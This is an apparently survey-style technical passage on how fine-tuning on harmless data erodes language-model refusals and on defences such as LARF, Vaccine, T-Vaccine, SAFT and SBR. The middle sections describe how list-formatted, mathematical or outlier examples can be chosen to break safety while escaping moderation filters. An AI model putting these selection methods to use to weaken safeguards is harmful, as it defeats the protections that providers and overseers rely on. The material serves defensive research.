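Suppose g_harm is (1, 0) and g_safe is (0, 1). Two examples with gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) are equally similar to the harmful data. But training on the first would also make refusals more likely, so it scores only 0.2, while the second scores 1.4.

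### How well the scores predicted damage

He and colleagues used keywords to remove harmful content and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of general instructions and answers, and took their examples from what remained. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples at a time for five epochs and then gave it 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The success rate was 0% for the original model and 65.8% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. The table shows the results for harmless data, averaged over five runs.

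| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by representation matching | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradient matching | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The harmless examples selected from Alpaca by their hidden states did about as much damage as the openly harmful ones. The five-point difference between them means little, because it disappears when any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success (94.6% against 95.3%). The selected examples also did more damage than the whole of Alpaca, although the researchers trained on the full dataset for only one epoch and in larger batches.

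Representation matching worked less well on Dolly. It still produced almost four times the success rate of random selection, but it fell well short of gradient matching, whose results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 17.4 points). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, representation matching ranked the data in the wrong order. The 100 examples most similar to harmful data led to a success rate of 18.3%, and the 100 least similar led to 47.3%. With gradient matching, the most similar examples led to 53.4% and the least similar to 19.4%.

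He and colleagues were not very surprised by this inconsistency. Two examples can have similar hidden states but change the weights differently, and safety depends on how the weights change. Gradients measure that change more directly but take much more computation.

Gradient matching was unreliable without the comparison with refusals. When the researchers ranked Alpaca examples only by similarity to harmful gradients, the highest-ranked examples led to a success rate of 46.6% and the lowest-ranked to 53.1%. When the ranking also included the comparison with refusals, the rates were 66.5% and 3.8%.

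The Alpaca examples that representation matching selected for Llama 2 7B also damaged other models. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them, attacks succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 25.9% after fine-tuning on random examples. The difference was smaller for Gemma 7B, at 49.3% compared with 34.2%.

### Lists, mathematics and outliers

Lists and mathematics were over-represented among the selected examples. On Alpaca, the top examples selected by representation matching all had answers written as lists or bullet points. Those selected by gradient matching were more varied. When the reference was the illegal-activities examples, 45 of the top 100 were requests for lists, and when it was hate speech, 32 were mathematics or unit conversions.

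To test whether the format was responsible, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, in some cases by little more than adding "1." at the start. The success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Random mathematics examples led to 56.3%. This is probably because safety training mainly constrains the first few tokens of an answer, and these examples train the model to open with something other than an apology.

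Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, showed that the search does not require harmful examples for comparison. They selected outliers, harmless examples with an unusually strong influence on the model, and these did about as much damage to Llama 2 7B as examples chosen by gradient matching. The simplest version of the score they used to find outliers mostly picked examples with very short answers. Training on these weakened refusals but made the model's answers too brief to be much use. Two standard moderation tools flagged few of the selected examples, so a provider that screens only for harmful content would miss most of them. Mixing as few as five safety examples into the training data reduced the harm.

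A provider therefore can't rely on an example's format as a warning sign. Long lists and very short answers can both do damage, and banning either would exclude a lot of ordinary data.

### Similarity to the safety data

The damage may also depend on the data that taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, proposed that refusals are more fragile when this safety data resembles the data used for later fine-tuning. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own chat models from the base version of Llama 2. From a pool of about 7,700 safety examples, they either selected 5,000 at random or used hidden states to select the 5,000 most or least similar to the fine-tuning data.

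Before fine-tuning, the resulting 7B models all had harmful scores near 7%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the score to 44.7% for the model with the most similar safety data, 41.3% for the random selection and 39.7% for the least similar. The gap grew to 10.33 points when the researchers also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data (27.7% against 17.3%). After fine-tuning on openly harmful data, however, the 7B model with the least similar safety data did slightly worse, at 69.7% against 67.0%.

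Hsiung and colleagues computed their hidden states with a model that had no safety training, so the similarity they measured probably reflects subject and format more than whether an answer refuses. Their finding therefore need not contradict gradient matching, which treats similarity to refusals as protective. They suggest that safety training on a narrow range of data produces refusals overfitted to that range, and that fine-tuning on similar data then disrupts them.

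A provider with several models could apply the finding by comparing a customer's upload with each model's safety data and fine-tuning the model whose data is least similar. However, the amount of safety data mattered more than how it was selected. A model trained on the whole pool had a harmful score of 32.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower than any model trained on 5,000 examples.

### Why harmless answers weaken refusals

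Fine-tuning could weaken refusals by making a model worse at recognising harmful requests, or by making it more willing to answer them. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for greater willingness. The paper computed a compliance direction as the difference between the mean hidden states for compliant answers to harmful requests and for refusals of the same requests. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama 3 8B's hidden states on harmful requests had moved considerably along this direction. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separated, which suggests that the model could still tell them apart.

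The ease of repair is consistent with this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 harmless examples, which severely weakened the models' refusals. Only ten safety examples were then needed to bring attack success back to 0%, and so few could hardly have taught the models from scratch what counts as harmful.

In October 2026, Wang, Hu and colleagues found in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless data damages a model's safety when it teaches the model a general shift from refusing to answering, which carries over to harmful requests.

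### Screening uploaded data

A score that finds damaging examples can also be used to remove them. The provider runs the customer's data through the model before training, scores each example by its hidden state, and discards those with the highest scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, LARF, in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*.

LARF first chooses a layer. The researchers strengthened and weakened each layer's weights by 10% or 20% and counted how many more or fewer harmless but suspicious-looking requests the model refused. They chose the layer with the greatest effect, which was layer 13 in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and layer 18 in Qwen2.5 7B. They then took the hidden state r at the end of each training example and compared it with two averages from the same layer, one for harmful requests with compliant answers and one for the same requests with refusals:

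score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe)

An example with cosines of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.3, so it is more suspicious than one with cosines of 0.8 and 0.8, which scores 0. DataShield ranks examples by how far they shift the model's hidden states along the compliance direction. Screening with persona vectors is similar but uses directions for character traits.

LARF was often better at detecting damaging examples than gradient matching, the gradient method of He and colleagues. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that each method ranked as most damaging. Attack success on one benchmark rose from 3.5% to 39.0% with LARF's examples, 12.5% with those from gradient matching, and 18.5% with random ones. LARF also found more damaging examples than gradient matching in Dolly, where representation matching had been weak. That weakness may therefore be partly due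 to how He and colleagues used hidden states, which they took from the final layer and compared only with those of harmful examples. LARF scored Alpaca in half an hour on one GPU, while gradient matching took three hours on four GPUs.

Finding the worst 1,000 examples is easier than making a whole dataset safe. For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and mathematics, removed the 2,000 that LARF ranked as most damaging, and fine-tuned on the rest. The table compares attack success after removing 2,000 random examples and after removing those ranked by LARF.

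| Model | Code | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.0% → 22.0% | 29.3% → 28.8% | 18.8% → 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5% → 10.3% | 11.0% → 10.3% | 14.5% → 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.5% → 31.5% | 25.8% → 20.5% | 26.3% → 25.5% |

Success fell by four to six points in four of the nine comparisons, and by less than one point or not at all in the other five. Scores on the customer's task stayed within about one point of those with random removal. LARF takes little compute, but its benefit is modest overall and close to zero for mathematics.

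### False alarms and the limits of screening

LARF ranks examples but does not determine how many are dangerous, so the provider has to choose a cut-off. A fixed 20% cut-off removes a fifth of every upload, even if the upload is harmless. If 100 of 10,000 examples cause most of the harm, a filter that removes 2,000 examples and catches all 100 also removes 1,900 unnecessarily. In that case, 95% of its removals are false alarms. The real rate is unknown because many examples cause the damage together, and there is no list of harmful examples to check against.

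In a much larger experiment, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026) used gradients to filter Tulu 3, a training set of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% most similar to unsafe answers. The success rate of GCG, the automated search for attack strings, fell from 47.7% to 37.0% on Qwen 3 1.7B and from 11.7% to 7.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, and scores on ordinary tasks mostly held up. But the filter discarded about 40% of the examples in two subsets of safety data, twice the overall rate. One of the discarded examples was a plain refusal of an illegal request. The score compared examples only with unsafe answers, so the filter may have removed safe examples merely because they covered the same subjects.

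Neither alternative filter did better. GCG's success rate on Qwen was 47.3% when a language model screened the same data for unsafe content, and 46.3% with the scoring rule of He and colleagues. Their rule had been good at finding the 100 worst examples in a small dataset, but that evidently does not guarantee that it can filter a large one well.

False alarms also affect some customers more than others. Someone building a mathematics tutor, for example, needs the kind of data that He and colleagues found most damaging. When they fine-tuned on the 100 GSM8K examples that gradient matching ranked as safest, accuracy rose from 18.4% to 19.2%, while random examples raised it to 21.0%. The difference is within the variation between runs, but it would matter if it persisted with more data.

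Even a filter with no false alarms might leave much of the damage. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, attack success rose from 6.2% to 76.2%. When they used the 100 examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data, it still reached 52.7%. They ranked the examples without comparing them to refusals, a method He and colleagues had found unreliable, so these may not have been the safest examples available. But the result for random examples does not depend on any ranking, and it suggests that the damage is not confined to a few bad examples.

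The training in that experiment was also harsh enough to lower the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to about 55%, which few customers would accept. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, attack success was only 2.4% and general knowledge barely changed, but attack success rose to 44.8% with 5,000 examples. How a provider trains the model can therefore matter at least as much as which examples it removes. Li and colleagues themselves say that "data-only filtering cannot fully prevent safety degradation" and recommend combining it with safer training methods.

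Even with more accurate scoring, someone with open weights can skip the screening or use the same scores to keep the examples a provider would discard. Vaccine is applied before the model's release, but it has also failed against fine-tuning on harmless data.

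## How Vaccine trains refusals to withstand drift

Vaccine is an alignment-stage defence. In *Vaccine* (2024), Huang, Hu and Liu trained models to keep giving safe answers when their hidden states were disturbed, hoping that those answers would also survive later fine-tuning. A provider does this once, without knowing what customers will upload, and every customer starts from the hardened model. Filters such as LARF and constraints such as ProCon have to run again for each customer.

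In its original tests, Vaccine moderately reduced the harm from fine-tuning on partly harmful data. In some later tests by other researchers, it left models less safe than they would have been without it.

### Harmful embedding drift

The idea for Vaccine came from an experiment on Llama 2 7B. Huang and colleagues gave the model ordinary safety training by supervised fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned copies of it on SST2, a dataset of sentences labelled as having positive or negative sentiment, with a different share of harmful examples mixed in for each copy. To measure drift, they ran the safety data through the model before and after this second fine-tuning and took the L2 distance between the two sets of attention-block outputs.

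The hidden states moved further as the share of harmful examples grew. Huang and colleagues, who use "embedding" to mean a hidden state, call this harmful embedding drift. The model's loss on the safety data and its harmful score also rose. Its accuracy on SST2, the customer's task, barely changed, so a provider that checked only that accuracy would have missed the damage.

These measurements show a correlation between drift and the loss of safety. The paper conjectures that drift is the cause, because a hidden state that has moved far enough may no longer encode the right information about the request. But training on harmful answers changes the weights, which could move the hidden states and separately make harmful answers more likely. In a later run, drift began to climb at about step 1,000 and the loss on the safety data at about step 1,500. That order fits the conjecture but does not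 rule out a common cause.

Huang and colleagues attribute the drift to fine-tuning's changes to the weight matrices. But harmless training data changes those matrices too, so this explains why hidden states move but not why refusals fail. An experiment in *Safety Anchor* (2026) has since shown that the size of the drift does not by itself determine the harm.

### Deriving the worst-case perturbation

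Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights w to minimise the loss L on the safety data. Vaccine also adds a vector ε_l, called a perturbation, to the attention output h_l of each layer l. It then minimises the loss under the most damaging perturbation of a limited size:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w, ε) ]

Here ε is the perturbations of all the layers joined into one vector, ‖ε‖ is its length, and ρ is the budget, the maximum length allowed. The inner maximisation searches for the change in hidden states that makes the safe answers least likely, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep those answers likely despite that change.

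An exact solution to the inner problem would take too much computation to repeat at every training step, so Vaccine uses a first-order approximation. Let g_l be the gradient of the loss with respect to h_l, which lists how fast the loss changes with each number in h_l. For small perturbations,

L(w, ε) ≈ L(w, 0) + Σ ε_l · g_l

The term L(w, 0) does not depend on ε, so the worst perturbation is the one that makes the sum as large as possible. If g is all the layers' gradients joined into one vector, the sum equals ε · g. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the sum is at most ρ‖g‖. It reaches that limit when ε has length ρ and points the same way as g, which gives each layer the perturbation

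ε_l = ρ × g_l / ‖g‖

Suppose a model has two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, and the perturbation budget is 2. The joint gradient has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the layers receive perturbations of size 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. Together these use the whole budget, because √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. The predicted rise in the loss is 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10. Using the whole budget on the more sensitive layer would give a predicted rise of 2 × 4 = 8.

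All layers share one perturbation budget, and a layer gets more of it if the loss is more sensitive to its output. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues introduced a variant called VaccineBooster in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026). It scales each layer's perturbation separately, so both layers in the example would receive a perturbation of size 2. Akram and colleagues found less harmful content with larger perturbations, but tested only ten prompts, with one run per setting.

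Putting the worst case back into the objective shows what Vaccine rewards. To a first approximation, it minimises

L(w, 0) + ρ‖g‖

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how sensitive that loss is to changes in the hidden states. The penalty does not restrain drift itself. Hidden states can still move a long way in directions that have no effect on the safe answers. Nor does it offer any guarantee once the drift exceeds the budget.

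In practice, each training step takes two forward-backward passes, where a forward pass computes the loss and a backward pass computes the gradients:

1. The program runs a batch of safety data through the model and computes the gradient at each layer's attention output, without changing the weights.
2. It calculates ε_l for every layer.
3. It runs the same batch again with ε_l added at each layer, and computes the gradient of the new loss with respect to the weights.
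4. It uses that gradient to update the weights, then discards the perturbations.

The finished model contains no perturbations and answers at normal speed.

### Results on partly harmful data

For the main test, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers. To simulate a customer's fine-tuning, they then trained it with LoRA for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, a mixture of SST2 and harmful data. A moderation model judged the answers to 500 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The table gives the harmful scores.

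| Harmful share of the customer's data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 6.2 points |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 7.6 points |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 9.8 points |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 7.0 points |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 3.4 points |

With 10% harmful data, accuracy on the customer's task was 93.8% with Vaccine, slightly below the 94.4% after ordinary safety training. Vaccine roughly doubled the time for each step of safety training, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, and added about 0.1 gigabytes of memory. But nearly half of the answers were still harmful (a harmful score of 48.2%).

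The attack caused only a few of those harmful answers. The Vaccine model already had a harmful score of 43.8% before the customer's fine-tuning, so its safety training had not worked very well. Vaccine's advantage was nearly as large with no harmful data (6.2 points) as with 10% (7.0 points). Much of the advantage may therefore come from something other than resistance to harmful examples, such as a safer starting point. With 20% harmful data, the advantage was small enough to be chance in a test of 500 requests.

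Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier training, kept the harmful score at 50.6% regardless of the share of harmful data. When 20% of the data was harmful, EWC was safer than Vaccine, but its accuracy on SST2 fell to 80.6%.

Vaccine also lowered the harmful score on other models and tasks. The reduction was 10 to 14 points on SST2, on a news classification task and on a set of general instructions, but only 3.4 points on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, where the score was still 65.0%. The GSM8K run was longer and used several times as much data. On SST2, too, Vaccine's harmful score rose with more data, from 41.4% with 500 examples to 55.4% with 2,500, with the harmful share fixed at 5%. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, later found that Vaccine's protection also weakened under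 longer attacks that used only harmful data.

Using separate sets of LoRA matrices for the safety training and the customer's data mattered about as much as the defence itself. Huang and colleagues merged the first set into the model's weights before training the second. When they used a single set for both stages, Vaccine's harmful score on SST2 was 55.2% instead of 48.9%.

### Perturbation size and random noise

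A larger budget makes the safety training harder and should make the resulting model more robust. Huang and colleagues tested this. They also replaced the calculated perturbations with random noise to see whether the direction of the perturbation matters.

| Perturbation | Harmful score | Accuracy on SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated, ρ = 1 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| Calculated, ρ = 2 | 49.0% | 93.6% |
| Calculated, ρ = 5 | 46.2% | 92.8% |
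| Calculated, ρ = 10 | 44.2% | 89.0% |
| Random, variance 0.001 | 56.4% | 93.8% |
| Random, variance 0.005 | 56.0% | 73.8% |
| Random, variance 0.1 | 37.2% | 56.4% |
| Random, variance 1 | 16.6% | 46.6% |

Budgets of 1 or less made little difference. Above that, the harmful score fell steadily, and accuracy fell with it.

Random noise gave a much worse trade-off between accuracy and harmfulness than the calculated perturbation. At an accuracy of about 94%, the harmful score was 56.4% with random noise and 49.0% with the calculated perturbation. The strongest noise produced the lowest harmful score in the table, but accuracy on SST2 fell to 46.6%, which is worse than guessing between the task's two possible answers. The model was probably too damaged to give a useful answer of any kind.

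The high dimension of the hidden states helps explain the difference. In 4,096 dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so to a first approximation it raises the loss only about a sixtieth as much as a calculated perturbation of the same size.

A test of a faster version of Vaccine is harder to reconcile with this account. Accelerated Vaccine calculates and applies a perturbation only at every τ-th step, and the published algorithm uses ordinary training in between. With τ = 100, the harmful score was 51.0%, compared with 50.4% for full Vaccine and 59.2% for ordinary safety training, and the extra training time almost disappeared. Huang and colleagues call this surprising. With τ = 10,000, the score was still only 53.2%. Safety training lasts 20,000 steps under the paper's standard settings, so only two steps would have included a perturbation, and two steps could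 hardly lower the harmful score by six points. Either the code differed from the published algorithm, or differences of this size can arise by chance between runs, in which case some of Vaccine's measured advantage could also be due to chance.

### How T-Vaccine chooses layers

In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), including Vaccine's lead author, Huang, tested whether every layer needs a perturbation. In Llama 2 7B, the harmful score was lowest, at 14.6%, when they perturbed only about the first 20 of the 32 layers. Perturbing all 32 raised it to 23.8%. They also found that the gradient on harmful requests with compliant answers was much smaller in the last ten layers. They concluded that a layer's gradient on harmful data could indicate how much that layer matters for safety.

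Their method, T-Vaccine, turns this into a lottery. Every 200 steps, the program computes the length s_l of the harmful-data gradient at each layer and gives the layer a selection probability of

p_l = s_l / Σ s

If three layers had gradients of lengths 6, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 60%, 30% and 10%. At each training step, the program draws eight layers according to these probabilities, applies Vaccine's perturbation to them and updates only their weights. Unlike Vaccine, the method needs some harmful examples during safety training. Liu and colleagues used 200.

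| Harmful share of the customer's data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 30.9% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 79.2% | 59.9% | 48.3% |

T-Vaccine's average harmful score over these five settings was 19.8%, against 28.0% for Vaccine. Both averaged about 92% accuracy on SST2, compared with 94.4% after ordinary safety training. Because frozen layers need less memory, T-Vaccine used only 23.5 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card, while Vaccine used 34.3.

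This experiment is also better evidence for Vaccine than the original one, because here the benefit does look like resistance to harmful examples. When the customer's data was harmless, all three models had harmful scores near 1%, probably because the safety data was better. Vaccine had no advantage then, but with 20% harmful data its harmful score was 26 points lower than that of ordinary safety training.

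Liu and colleagues attribute T-Vaccine's improvement to sparing layers that have little to do with safety. They describe Vaccine's perturbation as uniform, but it is already smaller in less sensitive layers, as the two-layer example showed. Vaccine measures sensitivity on safe answers, while T-Vaccine selects layers by their gradients on harmful ones. Most of the gain in safety could come from leaving the last layers alone rather than from the lottery, since perturbing roughly the first 20 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6%, about the same as T-Vaccine's 15.0%. The results were also noisy, with T-Vaccine's harmful score at 15.0% for a budget of 3, 19.8% for 4 and 10.6% for 5.

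### When Vaccine makes a model less safe

Both teams attacked their models with LoRA and a low learning rate. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which the attacker trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B on harmful data. Across three attack datasets and three benchmarks, Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training in eight of the nine combinations and equally badly in the ninth. In one combination, attacks succeeded 72.6% of the time with Vaccine and 56.0% without it.

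Harmless data can produce an even larger reversal. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses customer data with no harmful examples. The table shows attack success after fine-tuning on medical and financial data. RepNoise is another alignment-stage defence.

| Defence | Medical | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
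| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |

Fine-tuning on financial data removed most of the model's safety, whichever defence was used. The result on medical data is stronger evidence against Vaccine, because the undefended model stayed fairly safe and the other two defences helped slightly.

According to the paper, Vaccine perturbs hidden states along the gradient of the task loss, which pushes them towards harmful behaviour when the data contains no harmful examples. Medical training examples presumably show the model answering questions, not refusing them. A perturbation calculated from those examples makes answering harder, so training against it strengthens the model's tendency to answer and does nothing to protect refusals.

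However, Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine to calculate the perturbations from the loss on safety data and to finish before the customer's fine-tuning begins. If the ICML experiment calculated them from the customer's data, the 99% applies to a different procedure, and the original might do better. If the experiment followed the original procedure, something else must explain the result.

The earlier experiments do not settle the matter. With harmless SST2 data, Vaccine was safer than ordinary safety training in Huang and colleagues' test (42.4% against 48.6%) and about equal to it in Liu and colleagues' (1.2% against 1.0%). But SST2 is a poor test of this risk because its answers are single words. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model without safety training on SST2 alone, its harmful score fell from 72.6% to about 34%. The model had learned to give one-word replies, and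 answered a request about making counterfeit money with "counterfeit". Medical data that teaches a model to give full answers could raise the harmful score instead.

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* also used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how much harmless fine-tuning changes the hidden states. CKA subtracts the average from each set of hidden states and compares how the inputs are arranged relative to one another, with 1 meaning the same arrangement. The changes were concentrated in layers 28 to 32 for code and finance and in layers 18 to 22 for medical data, and mostly happened within the first 50 to 250 steps. But the average CKA stayed above 0.988. The paper infers that the failure is in the model's outputs, not its representations.

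If that is right, it counts against the conjecture behind Vaccine, since safety collapsed with very little drift. But CKA doesn't detect drift that moves every hidden state by the same amount in the same direction. The L2 distance could then be large while CKA stayed at exactly 1. CKA could largely miss the shift along a compliance direction that *DataShield* found, if that shift was similar across the inputs. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that the representations relevant to refusal stayed the same.

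The proposed remedy, called SAFT, changes what the perturbation is meant to disrupt. It keeps a frozen copy of the safe model as a reference and searches for the perturbation that moves the fine-tuned model's output furthest from the reference's. The search uses projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the size limit, where Vaccine takes one step. The distance between the outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

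KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give each possible next token. The divergence is 0 if the models agree. Suppose there are only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. Because the target is the safe model's behaviour, the perturbation does not depend on whether the customer's data includes harmful examples.

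A second component, RepAnchor, penalises squared changes in the hidden states, with more weight on the layers that drift most as measured by CKA. With both components, attack success was 2.5% after fine-tuning on code, 2.0% on finance and 4.0% on medical data, compared with 4.5% before fine-tuning. The model solved 78% of a set of programming problems, against 72% with ordinary fine-tuning. These results are for harmless data, so they do not show how well SAFT would resist the harmful examples that Vaccine was built to withstand. Like ProCon, SAFT is applied during fine-tuning, so it cannot protect open weights.

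## Safety Bottleneck Regularization and whether drift predicts harm

Vaccine is based on the conjecture that a model stops refusing harmful requests because its hidden states drift. In May 2026, Lu, Sha and colleagues tested this in *Safety Anchor* by training a model on harmful data while penalising drift, and the model still became harmful. They concluded that limiting drift throughout a network cannot protect refusals. Their own defence, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), uses a few harmful prompts and holds in place only the hidden state from which the model chooses the first token of its answer.

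In the SBR paper's tests, SBR kept the harmful score at about 6%, while Vaccine left it above 60%. A rival team later tested SBR under harsher conditions and found much weaker protection.

### Harm can rise while drift stays constant

Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 500 harmful examples for 600 steps. In one run, they penalised the L2 distance between the model's hidden states and those of the original safe model in every layer, and tracked the distance averaged over the layers. In another, they penalised the distance between the new weights and the original ones. For comparison, they trained the same model on 500 harmless SST2 sentences without a penalty.

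| What the penalty restrained | Step | Distance from the safe model | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 120 | about 35 | 12% |
| Hidden states | 480 | about 35 | 59% |
| Weights | 60 | 0.90 | 8% |
| Weights | 600 | 0.88 | 73% |

The harmless training moved both the hidden states and the weights further than this. Its weight distance exceeded 2.

These results are possible because drift measures how far a state has moved, but not in which direction. Suppose the safe state for a harmful request is (0,10), and the second number carries the refusal signal. Moving the state to (6,10) leaves the signal intact, while moving it to (0,4) removes more than half of it, but the drift is 6 in both cases. In thousands of dimensions, a state has far more room to move at a constant distance. If it has drifted 35 at each of two checkpoints, in directions at right angles to each other, it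 has moved about 49 between them with no change in measured drift. Training probably pushed the states outwards until the penalty balanced the gain from learning the harmful data, then kept improving the fit to that data at roughly the same distance.

Total drift is therefore a poor way for a provider to detect harmful fine-tuning, because any drift limit high enough to allow the SST2 training would also have allowed the harmful training.

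Only the harmful run carried a penalty, so the comparison with SST2 does not show that harmless training naturally causes more drift. Huang and colleagues had found that drift grew with the share of harmful data when training was unrestrained. Lu and colleagues also do not state which prompts they used to measure drift, and if they measured each run on its own training data, the two distances are not directly comparable. The rise in harm within the penalised run is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a comparison between runs. Even within that run, an average over layers could hide a large movement in one layer if others moved back towards their original states.

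The experiment undermines the idea that a small drift is enough to keep a model safe, but it doesn't test Vaccine itself. Lu and colleagues describe Vaccine as a method that inhibits drift, although it trains the model to keep giving safe answers despite drift. Vaccine's poor results in direct comparisons are better evidence against the method.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of harmless multilingual fine-tuning, provides further evidence that the size of a weight change doesn't determine its harm. In one run, fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers by 14.1 points. Two random changes to the weights, each as large as the real one in every part of the model, altered the rate by only +0.3 and −0.3 points. The direction of the change evidently mattered much more than its size.

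Lu and colleagues attribute the failure of their penalties to redundancy. A model with billions of weights has many ways to produce the same behaviour, so training can find one that a constraint doesn't block. To support this, they ran harmful fine-tuning eight times with a rank-1 LoRA, each time fixing the matrix A at different random values and training only B. The harmful score passed 65% in every run, even though the weight changes from different runs were almost perpendicular, with cosines below 0.01 in absolute value.

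But perpendicular weight changes can have the same effect on hidden states. Suppose B is (1,0) in two runs, while A is (1,0) in one and (0,1) in the other. The two weight changes are perpendicular, yet for the input (1,1) both add (1,0) to the output. The experiment is good evidence that harmful training can change the weights in many different ways, but it does not establish that those changes lead to different hidden states, which matters more for defences that act on hidden states.

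### Drift measures that do follow refusals

A more specific measure can still track the loss of refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's hidden states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, on each original model. They then applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They read the hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its answer.

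The separation measure is the gap between the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If the averages are 8 and 2 and the spread is 1, the separation is 6. If fine-tuning changes the averages to 5 and 2 and the spread to 1.2, the separation falls to 2.5, or 42% of its original value.

At the end of the request, every version kept at least 97% of the original separation, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the end of the template, versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 points kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the rest. Across all 138 versions, the rank correlation between the rise in compliance and the remaining separation was −0.87, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

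The size of the movement was much less informative. Even in versions that still refused, hidden states at the end of the template moved by a median of 0.84 times the original distance between the harmful and harmless averages. In versions with weaker refusals, the hidden states for harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, and they moved furthest for the requests a model complied with.

Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. The same level of separation also means different things in different models. Versions of Qwen3 32B with weakened refusals kept 57% to 76% of the separation, while some versions of Gemma 3 12B kept only 42% to 50%, although their compliance rose by at most 8 points. The measure is therefore useful for ranking versions of one model, but a single cut-off would not work for all models. The study also covers only harmless data, so it does not show whether the ranking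 would hold if someone deliberately tried to distort the probe's results.

The refusal direction can change even as safety improves. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another, while mixing in 500 safety examples. In some runs they trained the models on the answers in those examples, and in others they used the examples only to keep each model's output scores close to those of the original.

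On Mistral, learning the safe answers reduced attack success by an average of 51.1 points from the original model's level, compared with 5.4 points for matching the output scores. Yet matching the output scores kept the refusal direction closer to the original. Part of the safety gain came from indiscriminate refusal, since learning the answers also raised over-refusal by 53.4 points on a set of difficult harmless requests. Still, a provider could not have determined from the angle between the original and new refusal directions alone whether the model had become more or less willing to help with harm. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that preserving the original direction is "not a reliable proxy for behavioral safety".

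### How SBR anchors the final hidden state

SBR is also a limit on drift, but it applies to one layer, one token position and a few chosen prompts. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs several harmful prompts, called safety anchors, through the safe model. For each anchor, it stores the final-layer hidden state h₀ at the last token of the prompt. During fine-tuning, it runs the anchors through the changing model at every step and penalises the squared distance between the current state h and the stored one:

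total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (1/K) × Σ ‖h − h₀‖²

The ordinary loss comes from the customer's data, K is the number of anchors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The provider does not have to write refusals, because the stored states determine how the safe model would begin its answers.

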